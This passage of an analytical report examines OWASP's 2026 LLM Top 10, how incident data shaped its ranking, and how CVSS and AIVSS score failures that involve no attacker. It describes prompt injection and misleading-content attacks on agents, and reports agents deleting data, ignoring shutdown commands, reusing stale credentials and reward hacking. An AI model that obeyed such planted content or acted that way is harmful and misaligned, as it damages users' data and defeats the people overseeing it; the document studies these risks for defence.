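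| Baude's lecture notes, 2026 | Yes: renumbering pages does not require deleting files | Yes: the agent could reach the current syllabus | Yes: no confirmation before the deletion | No sign of either |
| AWS and Kiro, 2025 | Not clear | Yes, on Amazon's own account | Probably: Amazon added mandatory peer review afterwards | Unknown: the engineer may have approved the action |
| Air Canada, 2022 | No | No | No | Misinformation; the tribunal found the customer's reliance reasonable |
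| False court citations, since 2023 | No | No | No | Both: invented cases, which lawyers and litigants did not check |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | No: the tests required hacking tools | Yes: the models could reach the internet | Partly: nobody monitored the tests in real time | Not in OWASP's sense: the false statement came from people |

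## What did OWASP's 2026 incident data show?

Individual cases show that chatbots and agents can cause damage without an attacker, but they don't show how common such failures are compared with attacks. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its practitioners' votes with thousands of incident records for the first time. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident records. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

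The data are consistent with the idea that security experts overlook failures without attackers, but do not establish it. Neither OWASP's announcement nor the detailed reports on the edition give the number of incidents in each category that had no attacker.

### How did OWASP combine the votes and the incidents?

Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. It then built classifiers, which are programs that assign each record to a category. The classifiers identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort, leaving out 1,075, or about 14%.

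The reports differ on where the records came from. Help Net Security and the software security company Mend.io, in its article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, mention an AI-harm database as well as vulnerability databases. Invicti and the security testing company Citadelo (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: What Actually Changed*, mention only vulnerability databases. OWASP very probably used both kinds, because Wilson co-chairs the project and neither Invicti nor Citadelo denies that a harm database was a source. None of these reports names the harm database.

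OWASP (2026) describes the records as "real-world AI security incidents", but "incidents" may be too strong a word for some of them. Entries in harm databases normally describe something that went wrong, while entries in vulnerability databases usually describe a flaw, which a researcher may have reported before anyone was harmed.

The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leads said that the list is a consensus product and that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement. They thought a one-quarter weight was enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the incident data differed widely. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. He said the risks had been purely theoretical when the list began.

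An invented example shows roughly how the weighting works. Suppose an entry is 9th in the vote and 2nd in the incident record:

0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25

A lower score means a higher place on the list. The entry would score 9 on the vote alone and 5.5 with equal weights. The incident data therefore improve its position, but they cannot raise it to second place against the voters' judgement. Its final place also depends on the other entries' scores.

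But OWASP cannot simply have averaged positions this way. Prompt injection was first in the vote and no higher than 11th in the record, so it would have scored at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure was second in the vote, and Invicti says the vote and the record fully agreed about it. If it was second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place from prompt injection.

The reports do not give the formula, but OWASP may have combined scores instead of positions, so that a large lead in the vote counted for more than a narrow one. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, prompt injection might score 100 in the vote and 10 in the record, for a weighted total of 77.5. Disclosure might score 70 and 90, for a total of 75, and would stay second. The project leads could also have adjusted the order by hand, but ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every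 final ranking.

### Misinformation rose, but by how much?

According to Invicti, misinformation had the widest gap of any entry between the vote and the incident record. It rose from ninth place to seventh, which Help Net Security attributes to the incident data.

The two-place change is relative to the 2025 edition, so it does not measure the effect of the data. Measuring that would require the entry's rank from the 2026 vote alone, which the reports describe only as near the bottom. If voters had put it tenth, the data would have raised it three places.

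OWASP attributes the large number of incidents to software increasingly acting on a model's output. The project leads told Help Net Security that outputs now drive tool calls, generate code and authorise actions, so a wrong answer can cause financial loss or disrupt operations. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that this failure "lands more often than the vote assumes". Invicti thinks that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past, and that even seventh place is probably too low.

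This explanation is plausible, but a high total does not show that agents caused the incidents. False court citations are also misinformation, and they cause trouble when a lawyer trusts a chatbot, without any automated workflow. If most of the records are like that, practitioners may have underestimated an old problem rather than missed a new one. To find out, OWASP would have to separate incidents in which a person acted on the output from those in which software did.

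### Did the vote and the record agree about excessive agency?

Most reports say that the expert vote and the incident data agreed on excessive agency. Help Net Security attributes the risk's rise to third place to both, and Citadelo also says that expert opinion and the incident record agree. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which has a commercial interest in the finding, calls excessive agency the risk where the two "agree most clearly".

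Invicti describes excessive agency in almost the same words, but it also calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry where the vote and the data fully agree. Citadelo reports that this agreement is why OWASP is most confident in its ranking of disclosure. Taken literally, Invicti's "the one entry" means that the vote and the data do not fully agree on excessive agency.

Both descriptions can be right if they refer to different kinds of agreement. Disclosure may have ranked the same in the vote and the record, while excessive agency ranked slightly differently in each, but above sixth in both (for example, third in the vote and fifth in the record). This is the most likely reading, but only the separate rankings could confirm it.

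Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that a reason for the rise was the change in LLM applications. When the list began, most were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. By 2026, agents with memory, file access and the ability to carry out long tasks had become normal. More agents would produce more incidents even if each were as safe as before, so a higher count would not show that individual agents had become more dangerous.

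Positions on the list are also relative. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, not because handling output had become safer. Similarly, excessive agency could have gained a place partly because supply chain problems worried voters less.

### Why were there so few prompt injection incidents?

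OWASP attributes the low count of injection incidents to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it says teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the public count understates a risk that companies spend a lot of money to control. Invicti is more definite and says low counts mean "the defenses are working".

Other statements from OWASP and the security industry make this harder to accept. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" two months before the new edition came out. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said that every available measure makes a successful injection less likely,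 but none rules it out.

A problem can remain unsolved and still cause few recorded incidents. If a company gives its mail assistant read-only access, an attacker may fool the model but cannot send anything. The injection succeeds without doing enough damage for anyone to report it. In that case, the low count would be evidence that limits on agency work, but would be little evidence of how well models resist manipulation. The reports disagree about which defence is responsible for the low count, as DCOD credits filters that companies install to block malicious input.

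Defence also cannot explain all of the low count. Invicti says that injections hidden in images, audio or video are a growing danger that companies mostly do not defend against. If so, the small number of recorded attacks through those routes needs another explanation.

The classifiers may have sorted incidents by their result. In the attack on OWASP's mail assistant, the attacker gets in through prompt injection, excessive agency makes the damage possible, and the leak of private mail is sensitive information disclosure. If the classifiers chose only one category for each record, they might have counted such a leak as disclosure, which would have made prompt injection seem rarer than it was. The reports do not say whether a record could belong to more than one category.

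Gaps in the databases could have the same effect. A company that finds an injection in its own internal assistant may fix it without publishing anything. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, criticised a news story about a supposed surge in SQL injection, an attack in which input to a website alters a database command. The story's figures came from the National Vulnerability Database, which takes its entries from CVE, a catalogue of known flaws. Jericho pointed out that CVE openly makes no promise to cover every public disclosure. The post is old and the reports do not name OWASP's vulnerability databases, but any such count depends on what people report and what the database accepts.

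Attackers may also have made fewer attempts than practitioners feared. They can already get into many companies using stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws, and they have little reason to use a new method if an old one works.

### What could confirm the defence explanation?

The number of attempted attacks would be the most useful evidence. Ten successful injections would suggest strong defences if attackers had tried 10,000 times, but if they had tried only 20 times, half the attacks would have succeeded and the low count would mainly reflect attackers' lack of interest. A public database of successes doesn't include the number of attempts. Companies' logs of blocked attempts could help, as long as the companies also looked for attacks that got through.

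Researchers could also compare well-defended and poorly defended applications that attract similar attacks. If OWASP's explanation is right, the poorly defended ones should suffer many more successful injections.

OWASP could use its existing records to test whether its method of sorting incidents lowers the injection count. It could label each of the 6,639 incidents with every weakness involved and then count how many began with an injection. If many of the disclosure and excessive agency incidents did, the sorting method, rather than strong defences, would explain part of the low count.

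Without such evidence, the explanation is hard to disprove. A high incident count would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP interprets a low count as a sign that companies are fighting a serious risk. The ranking may still be right, but it rests on the practitioners' judgement, with little support from the incident counts.

### Do experts overlook failures without attackers?

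Mend.io says that practitioners think mainly in terms of attacks, while "the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker in them at all". The company gives no costs to support this, and OWASP compared how often incidents occur, not how much they cost.

The most common type of incident may not have the highest total cost. Suppose 500 cases of misinformation cost £2,000 each, for a total of £1 million, while 20 prompt injections cost £100,000 each, for a total of £2 million. Misinformation would be 25 times as common but half as costly overall, so a practitioner who knew about every case could still reasonably rank injection higher.

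Voters may have been making this kind of judgement. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, whereas the incident data show what has caused harm. A practitioner might know that models often give wrong answers but rank the problem low because a security team can do little about it. The gap between the vote and the incident data would show that voters were ignorant only if OWASP had asked them to estimate how often each failure happens.

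The choice of databases also affects the result. A false answer from a chatbot would rarely qualify for a vulnerability database, which collects flaws that someone could exploit, but a harm database is designed to include accidents. Most of the misinformation records therefore probably came from the harm database, although the reports do not give the number of records from each source.

The proportions could greatly change the ranking. In the invented example below, misinformation makes up 1% of the vulnerability records and 60% of the harm records.

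| Mix of 1,000 records | Misinformation from vulnerability databases | Misinformation from the harm database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 vulnerability, 100 harm | 9 | 60 | 69 |
| 500 vulnerability, 500 harm | 5 | 300 | 305 |

The total more than quadruples even though nothing in the world has changed. OWASP would need to publish a separate ranking for each source to show how much misinformation's high rank depends on the mix of sources.

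Classifier errors could also inflate a category. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records describe misinformation. A classifier finds 45 of them but also mislabels 4% of the other 950 as misinformation, which adds 38 false cases. It reports 83 cases instead of 50, although it sorts more than 95% of the records correctly. The reports give no error rate for OWASP's classifiers.

OWASP's "misinformation" category covers model output that is wrong or unsupported, whether or not anyone intended it. Harm databases may also include deepfake fraud and political propaganda, which many people would call misinformation. A classifier could easily follow this everyday meaning and add incidents with a deliberate deceiver to the category, where they would wrongly count as evidence that failures without attackers are common.

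The 1,075 records that the classifiers left out are another source of uncertainty. If they were a random sample, excluding them would make little difference. But short technical notices may be more likely to lack detail than accounts of a public failure. If so, the sorting would overrepresent misinformation relative to flaws that researchers describe in a sentence or two.

The vote is some evidence that practitioners do not generally overlook failures that involve no attacker. They ranked excessive agency highly, even though its definition doesn't require an attacker. They also ranked sensitive information disclosure near the top, and Infosecurity Magazine says this typically happens after users accidentally enter confidential data that the model later reveals to others.

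This evidence is not conclusive either, because voters may have had attacks in mind when they voted on those entries. London called agents that take actions "a qualitatively different attack surface", which suggests that he saw excessive agency mainly as an opportunity for attackers. A practitioner worried about an agent obeying a malicious email could cast the same vote as one worried about an agent misunderstanding a request.

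Practitioners ranked misinformation much lower than it ranked in this set of records, and the gap is large enough to be worth investigating. Practitioners may be overlooking a danger, or misinformation may be frequent but less severe than other risks. The gap could also result from how OWASP assembled and sorted the records.

To test the broader claim, OWASP would need to record what triggered each incident as well as its category. This is feasible, since Cyera has already compiled 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker. Some incidents would be hard to label, such as when a developer installs a malicious package whose name a model invented. Other records may not give the trigger, and OWASP would have to count those separately rather than assume they were accidents.

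## What do attack-centred lists miss, and what do they catch?

The format of OWASP's entries makes accidents easy to overlook. In the 2025 entry on misinformation, OWASP puts the inaccurate medical chatbot under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios", then explains that "there is no need for an active attacker" for the company to suffer damage. The example is useful but contradicts its heading, a mismatch already present in version 0.5.

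A tester working from the entry's scenarios can play the attacker in the one about invented package names by collecting the names and checking whether anyone could register them. The chatbot scenario has no attacker, so a useful test would be to describe ordinary symptoms to the chatbot and have a doctor count the wrong answers.

An attack-centred list describes, ranks and tests weaknesses by what an attacker could do with them. OWASP's LLM list is only partly attack-centred, because its definitions of excessive agency and misinformation don't require an attacker. But people who apply the list often assume there is one anyway.

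### How guidance and tools add an attacker

Android Developers begins its guidance on excessive agency with a definition that mentions no attacker, but the four reasons it gives for concern all involve one. An attacker could command the model to delete files, trick it into leaking data, hijack its ability to send messages, or make it repeat resource-intensive operations until the app stops responding. All four could also happen by mistake.

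Fewer tools, narrower permissions and a confirmation dialog for risky actions are recommended as defences against attacks, but they also protect against accidents. A developer whose app never reads anything from strangers may decide that the attack-based reasons don't apply and skip the measures.

Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024) defines excessive agency as a model's ability to act outside its intended purpose. This definition doesn't require an attacker, but the paper's attack chains all start with prompt injection. In one, a website's chatbot invites new users by calling an internal service that can also delete accounts and assign roles. Kroll warns that a user could manipulate the chatbot into calling those functions. The chatbot could also delete an account by mistake after an honest request to "remove Anna from the invitation list".

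If a team deploys model-written code without checking it, Kroll says that "the model is vulnerable to overreliance". This wording is also odd, because the weakness is in how the team works.

The clearest case is Escape's *LLM Overreliance*, a documentation page for a security scanner. It describes overreliance as users trusting output without evaluating it critically, and advises companies to educate their users. But the two labels given to the problem don't fit an employee who believes a wrong answer. The scanner's identifier for the check begins with "injection", and the page classifies the problem under CWE-200, MITRE's entry for exposing sensitive information to someone unauthorised.

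Escape also gives the problem a severity rating that assumes no user needs to take part, but overreliance requires a person or program to rely on the output. The page shows a score of 4.7, although the values it lists produce 7.2 under the standard formula. The filing may reflect what a scanner can do, since it can send prompts to a model and inspect the replies but cannot observe whether an employee believes them.

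### Can the standard severity score describe an accident?

Escape's rating uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The specification for version 4.0 is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) by FIRST, a nonprofit that supports security incident response teams. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides calculators for earlier versions and sorts the scores into bands such as "medium" and "high". A company that prioritises fixes by CVSS score will have trouble ranking a weakness that CVSS cannot describe.

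Strictly, CVSS does not cover accidents. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that somebody can exploit and an attacker as "a human person" who tries to violate a system's security policy. Trying to score an accident shows which parts of CVSS depend on an attacker.

Suppose a hotel employee tells a booking agent to "clear the March bookings", meaning only those for a cancelled conference. The agent has full access to the booking database and deletes every reservation for March. The table applies the main CVSS metrics to this accident.

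| Metric | What it measures | Does it make sense here? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close an attacker must get to the system | No |
| Attack complexity | Which defences an attacker must get around | No |
| Attack requirements | Conditions in the deployment that an attack depends on | Partly: the accident requires all the bookings to be in one database |
| Privileges required | The access an attacker needs before starting | No |
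| User interaction | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | No: the employee is the only person involved |
| Confidentiality | Disclosure of restricted information | Yes: no loss |
| Integrity | Damage to the trustworthiness of data | Yes: a serious loss |
| Availability | Interruption of the system itself | Yes: no loss if the booking software still runs |
| Effects on other systems | The same three kinds of loss elsewhere | Yes: the cleaning schedule may now be wrong |
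| Exploit maturity | Whether attacks or attack code are known | No |
| Security requirements | How much the organisation depends on each kind of protection | Yes: a hotel needs accurate bookings |

In CVSS, FIRST's scoring system for vulnerabilities, the metrics for damage mostly work for failures that involve no attacker, although FIRST often words them in terms of what an attacker achieves. The metrics for how the damage comes about mostly don't fit such failures, but an analyst still has to fill them in because FIRST requires a value for every metric in the base score.

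One way around this is to imagine a malicious employee who gives the same instruction. The resulting score is valid for sabotage but not for a misunderstanding, and it does not show how likely the misunderstanding is.

Another way is to enter the agent's own privileges under "privileges required". But FIRST gives the highest scores to flaws that an attacker can exploit with no privileges, so a booking agent with full access would score lower than one with limited access, when for excessive agency it should score higher.

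Exploit maturity causes a different problem, because FIRST's lowest value, "unreported", applies when nobody knows of an attack or of code for one. The same accident could happen at a hundred hotels every week and still count as unreported. But if an analyst leaves the metric undefined, FIRST assumes the worst case, that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

CVSS also has no metric for how often a failure occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. Attack complexity, perhaps the closest metric, excludes even the number of attempts an attacker needs. CVSS leaves out money lost and the number of customers affected, which may be the two most important facts for the hotel. FIRST advises organisations to consider these separately.

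The medical chatbot is even harder to score. The levels of integrity loss describe altered data, and the chatbot has altered none, although FIRST's definition of integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information" sounds as if it could include false medical advice. CVSS also has a safety value for predictable injuries, starting at major injury to one person. A harmed patient could meet that threshold, but FIRST applies the value only to injuries that result from exploiting a vulnerability.

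Industries can add their own groups of metrics to CVSS (FIRST mentions safety and healthcare as examples), but they cannot change the existing definitions. Any new score has to adjust a CVSS score, so an accident metric would still be based on an imagined attack.

FIRST designed CVSS for comparing vulnerabilities, so these gaps are not faults in it. They cause problems when a company uses CVSS to prioritise a list that includes accidents.

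### Does OWASP's own score for agents work better?

OWASP has a separate project that adapts CVSS to agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
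- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include how far the agent can act without a person's confirmation, how powerful its tools are, how long it keeps information, and how much its behaviour varies given the same input. Strong safeguards reduce the final score by up to a third.

Two of these factors correspond closely to excessive agency, and neither depends on an attacker. The hotel's agent would score 1 for autonomy and 1 for tools whether the danger was sabotage or a misunderstanding. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy and tools rather than concentrating on patching the original flaw. Those restrictions would help the hotel against both sabotage and misunderstandings.

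Two of the ten examples OWASP works through involve nobody hostile. In one, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them. To justify its CVSS score of 8.7, OWASP adds an attacker with a standard user account who was not in the scenario.

In the other example, a programming flaw leaves gaps in the logs of several agents, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. OWASP takes "privileges required" to mean the privileges of an ordinary user whose actions go unlogged. This reading is sensible for accidents, but it departs from FIRST's definition.

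The threat multiplier brings back another assumption about attacks. It is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. For the faulty logs, with a CVSS score of 5.3 and factors totalling 6.5, the default of 0.97 gives:

(10 − 5.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.96, and 5.3 + 2.96 = 8.3 after rounding.

With a multiplier of 0.5, the uplift falls to 1.53 and the score to 6.8, which moves the flaw from "high" to "medium" even though the logs would fail just as often. An assessor can avoid the downgrade by keeping the default multiplier, but that assumes somebody has demonstrated an attack.

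At the other extreme, the formula can give a high score to an agent with no flaw. If the CVSS score were 0 and the factors totalled 8, the result would be 7.8. All of OWASP's examples start from a CVSS score of at least 2.1, so this may never arise in practice, but it shows that the uplift measures only what an agent could do. OWASP writes that agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula has no term for the probability of an error.

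AIVSS is weaker on overreliance. An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a person always approves its actions, even if that person approves them without reading them. A company could therefore lower its agent's score by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

OWASP's AIVSS document also puts a failure with no attacker under an attack heading. Its "Example attack scenarios" include a trading agent that misinterprets a prompt, makes unauthorised high-risk trades and ignores commands to shut down, so staff have to disconnect it from the network.

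A neighbouring OWASP scenario handles this better because it covers both accident and attack. A privileged agent deletes the root directory when it should only have cleared a cache, either because it misread an instruction or because of prompt injection. OWASP blames the same missing safeguards in both cases, such as confirmation for destructive actions. If the LLM list used this format, readers could see that one weakness has two kinds of cause.

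### What do attack-based tests leave out?

Kroll reports that 92% of its AI security assessments found a prompt injection vulnerability, and rates 80% of those vulnerabilities as high or medium risk. Because these figures come from skilled testers trying to make applications misbehave, they don't measure how often applications misbehave when people use them as intended.

An attack test searches for a weakness, and a single success proves that one exists. Measuring accidents means counting failures across many ordinary tasks. If an agent makes a damaging mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. It takes around 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A model's output can also vary between runs, so an agent that handles a request correctly once may still fail on the same request later.

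The ordinary requests in a test also have to be as unclear as real ones. A tester who writes "delete the bookings for the cancelled conference" has already specified which bookings to delete. A better test would include "clear the March bookings" and check whether the agent asks which ones. Attackers rarely need unclear requests, because they know what they want the agent to do.

Attack tests can also be misleading about how serious a false answer is. Kroll notes that prompt injection often seems harmless when only the person manipulating the model sees the result, and gives the example of a user who gets a chatbot to output that 2 + 2 is 5. That user isn't fooled, but the same error might fool an accountant who asked an honest question and received a wrong total.

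User habits are the hardest part to test with an attack. A tester can confirm that an agent stops and waits for approval, but not that employees will keep reading what they approve. A week-long security test may end before approval fatigue sets in.

### Why start with attackers anyway?

An attack test can reveal the worst accident a system could have long before it happens, because an attacker looks for the most harmful thing the system can do, while accidents can involve anything it does. The hotel's agent may work for years before it misunderstands a request badly enough to delete a month of bookings, but a competent attacker would try to make it delete them on the first day.

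In CVSS, FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the system well. Most attackers do not, but the assumption is useful for design because a limit that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against someone who makes a mistake.

Kroll recommends three layers of defence for a model that searches a database: a prompt telling it not to change anything, code that rejects its requests to change data, and a read-only database account. An attack or an ordinary mistake can defeat the prompt, just as either can defeat a refund limit written only in a model's instructions, but the other two layers stop both.

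A filter for malicious input helps only against attacks, while removing permissions reduces the risk of both attacks and accidents. A company that responds to a failed attack test by improving its filter has learned almost nothing about accidents. The value of an attack-centred list for preventing accidents therefore depends heavily on which remedies it recommends.

Attackers also deserve priority because they adapt, which usually makes a partial defence less useful against a determined attacker than against accidents. If a developer fixes the wording that caused half of an agent's mistakes, the number of mistakes should fall by about half. But when one of two attack routes is blocked, the attacker can switch to the other, and the damage may not fall at all.

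The argument is weaker for actions the agent must be able to perform. A cap on refunds still lets through any mistake below it, and an attacker might ignore such small amounts, so an attack test would not catch those mistakes. The argument also covers little of the risk from wrong advice, where the damage comes from what people do with an answer rather than from the system's access.

### When do accidents cost more?

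Whether accidents or attacks deserve more attention depends partly on their total cost. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes that cost $50 each, and one successful attack costs $5,000. Accidents are 10 of the 11 incidents (91%) but only $500 of the $5,500 lost (9%).

On these figures, a company should spend most of its effort on attacks. The priority reverses if the agent makes more than 100 mistakes, which is 1% of its tasks, or if the average mistake costs more than $500. The table shows several ways this could happen, each changing only one part of the original example.

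| Change | Losses from accidents | Losses from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $5,000 |
| The agent makes 200 mistakes | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Each mistake costs $800 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| One of the 10 mistakes costs $20,000 | $20,450 | $5,000 |
| An attack succeeds only once in 200,000 tasks | $500 | $250 on average |
| A limit stops any incident from costing more than $100 | $500 | $100 |

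The row with one expensive mistake is probably the most realistic warning. An average of $50 is plausible for wrong dates and misdirected messages, but a single deleted database can cost more than all of those mistakes combined. A company that has recorded only small mistakes may not have run its agent long enough to see a large one.

The last row shows how successful security work can change the priority. The limit cuts losses from attacks by 98% but doesn't reduce losses from small mistakes, which now make up five-sixths of the total. This supports dealing with attackers first, as long as the company turns to the small mistakes afterwards.

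In the figures, attacks and accidents are also separate problems with separate budgets. The company can justify a measure that reduces both kinds of loss, such as removing the ability to delete records, without knowing which kind is larger. The comparison matters most for measures that reduce only one kind, such as an injection filter for attacks or a more accurate model for accidents.

A small company might survive 100 losses of $50 but not one of $5,000, even though the totals are the same. It could reasonably give the rare event more weight than its expected cost alone would justify, whatever the cause.

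### When false information is the attack

Some attacks work by giving a model false information, which makes the distinction between misinformation and attack less clear. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker doesn't need to inject instructions into an agent, because a convincing lie in a document the agent reads can be enough.

Two of the paper's examples involve a website that sells airline tickets for £100. In the first, the page tells agents to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. This is prompt injection, and a filter could look for the command. In the second, the page contains no command but promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This is an attack only if the promise is false. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket would be doing its job by considering the offer.

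Schlichtkrull distinguishes four levels of intent behind misleading documents. A rumour may be false without anyone intending to deceive. Satire is deliberately false but not meant to fool people. Disinformation is meant to fool them, and "botbait" is disinformation made specifically for AI agents. Schlichtkrull's example of botbait is fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human buyers away but are meant to trap automated ones.

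An agent that accepts a false claim could cause the same damage at all four levels. The person investigating the loss may be unable to tell a rumour spread in good faith from a planted one, because the text could be identical. Schlichtkrull's classification of attacks includes rumours spread in good faith, much as OWASP's attack scenarios include a chatbot that causes harm without an attacker.

Schlichtkrull tested how often models pass such claims on, using 60 scenarios about subjects such as finance, healthcare and charity. In each, a research agent received a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models included the document in 88.6% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 61.7%. Documents about charities were included almost every time.

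The models did much better when Schlichtkrull added a sentence refuting the document and a critical description of its source, with 18 of the 19 passing on 10% or fewer. But Schlichtkrull supplied correct, relevant evidence, which a real agent would have to find itself. Schlichtkrull reports that leading automated fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real claims. The scores also cover only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform differently.

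The proposed defence still matters for OWASP's list because checking whether a claim is true works regardless of who wrote it or why. A measure against ordinary misinformation can therefore also stop an attack. The reverse is often true of excessive agency, where defences against attackers also protect against accidents. A filter for hidden commands would miss both the false refund offer and the innocent rumour.

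### Should a security list include accidents?

One answer is that security has always included failures that need no attacker. Its traditional aims include availability as well as confidentiality and integrity, and a careless administrator who disconnects a server makes it just as unavailable as an attack would. NIST's definition of a threat covers accidental events for the same reason. OWASP's 2025 web list includes entries on insecure design and on mishandling exceptional conditions. The second concerns software that responds badly to errors and unusual situations, and a lost network connection can trigger such a failure without an attacker.

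This history strongly supports including excessive agency, because security teams have long managed permissions. The case for including misinformation is weaker, because security teams normally protect data from unauthorised changes, and few are qualified to judge whether a model's medical advice is correct.

The opposing argument is that a wider list blurs responsibility. If wrong medical advice counts as a security vulnerability, the hospital's security team may have to answer for it, while the doctors and product managers who understand the problem assume that someone else is dealing with it. Chris Hughes commented in 2023 that overreliance is not necessarily a direct technical vulnerability, which points to the same difficulty.

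OWASP's AIVSS guidance offers a partial solution by dividing the work. Developers explain how the agent operates, business owners decide how much risk is acceptable, and a reliability and policy engineer turns the assessment into enforceable limits. This could work for a large company, but a small one may have a single developer in all these roles, who would probably find one list that mentions both kinds of failure more useful than two separate lists.

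Including risks that need no attacker also leaves less room for attacks, because the list has only ten places. Version 0.5 included overreliance and narrowly left out model theft, although OWASP included both in the next version. Nobody has measured whether the wider scope makes developers pay less attention to the remaining attacks.

The dilution argument is most convincing for errors that security controls could not affect, such as a dull summary or a poor restaurant recommendation, and much less convincing when a wrong answer triggers a payment or deletes a record. In those cases the remedy is often a permission, a limit or an independent check, which security teams already know how to build. Removing such failures from the list because they involve no attacker would make security teams, who are best placed to contain them, less likely to address them.

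## How do other schemes classify failures without an attacker?

Suppose a version of the mail assistant can delete messages as well as read them, and it fails twice with no attacker involved. First, a user asks it to delete old newsletters, and it also permanently deletes a folder of client correspondence. Later, its summary gives the wrong deadline for a contract, and the user believes it and misses the real one.

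In OWASP's LLM list, the lost folder falls under excessive agency and the wrong deadline under misinformation. Other schemes sort failures by intent, kind of harm or the attacker's methods, and several have no category for at least one of these accidents.

### Intentional and unintentional failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists attacks and accidents together because existing taxonomies covered one or the other. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by "an active adversary". In an unintentional failure, a machine learning system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The paper's tables contain 11 attacks and six unintentional failures.

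"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" has a category that fits the lost folder, called side effects, in which a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. The lost folder could also count as incomplete testing, another of the paper's categories, if the developer had tried the assistant only on an unrealistic inbox, which may be what happened with OpenClaw.

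The wrong deadline doesn't fit clearly into any of the paper's six categories. One of them might explain why the model got the date wrong, but none covers the user who believed it, because all six concern how a system behaves rather than what people do with its output. The omission is understandable, since most of the paper's examples come from image recognition and from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

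Accidents also get less detail than attacks. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but they give every unintended failure the same entry, "safety of the system". They also noticed that developers and lawyers often mapped a machine learning failure to a familiar software attack such as data theft. Much of the guidance on excessive agency is similarly biased toward attacks.

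Sorting failures by intent can be difficult. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks no traditional access rule, because they send only the kind of request any user could send. The logs of such an attack could look like those of an accident, as they could in the WorkOS intrusion.

### What is reward hacking?

Reward hacking, which Siva Kumar and colleagues also class as unintended, means meeting a stated goal in a way the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed. A mail assistant rewarded for reducing the number of unread messages, for example, could score perfectly by deleting them all. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, such as write access to the file that records the score.

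Designers usually fix a flawed reward by changing it, and a gap in the environment by closing it. Closing the gap resembles OWASP's remedy for excessive agency, because both can involve removing access the task doesn't require. But reward hacking explains why a model produced a harmful output, while OWASP's definition of excessive agency doesn't specify the cause. An agent can have both problems.

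Deleting the folder was reward hacking only if it improved some measure that the assistant had learned to improve. If the model misread "old newsletters", the deletion was an ordinary mistake. Reward hacking does describe the chatbot that gives polarising answers to increase engagement, which has had no clear place in OWASP's list since the first draft's alignment entry disappeared.

The term now covers so much that a single count would be hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, applies it both to tampering with the software that runs a test and to neglecting any aspect of quality that nobody measures. It advises against combining these into one rate.

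The survey also cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning can encourage exploits, but it comes from one family of older models under one test procedure.

### Why does Microsoft separate safety from security?

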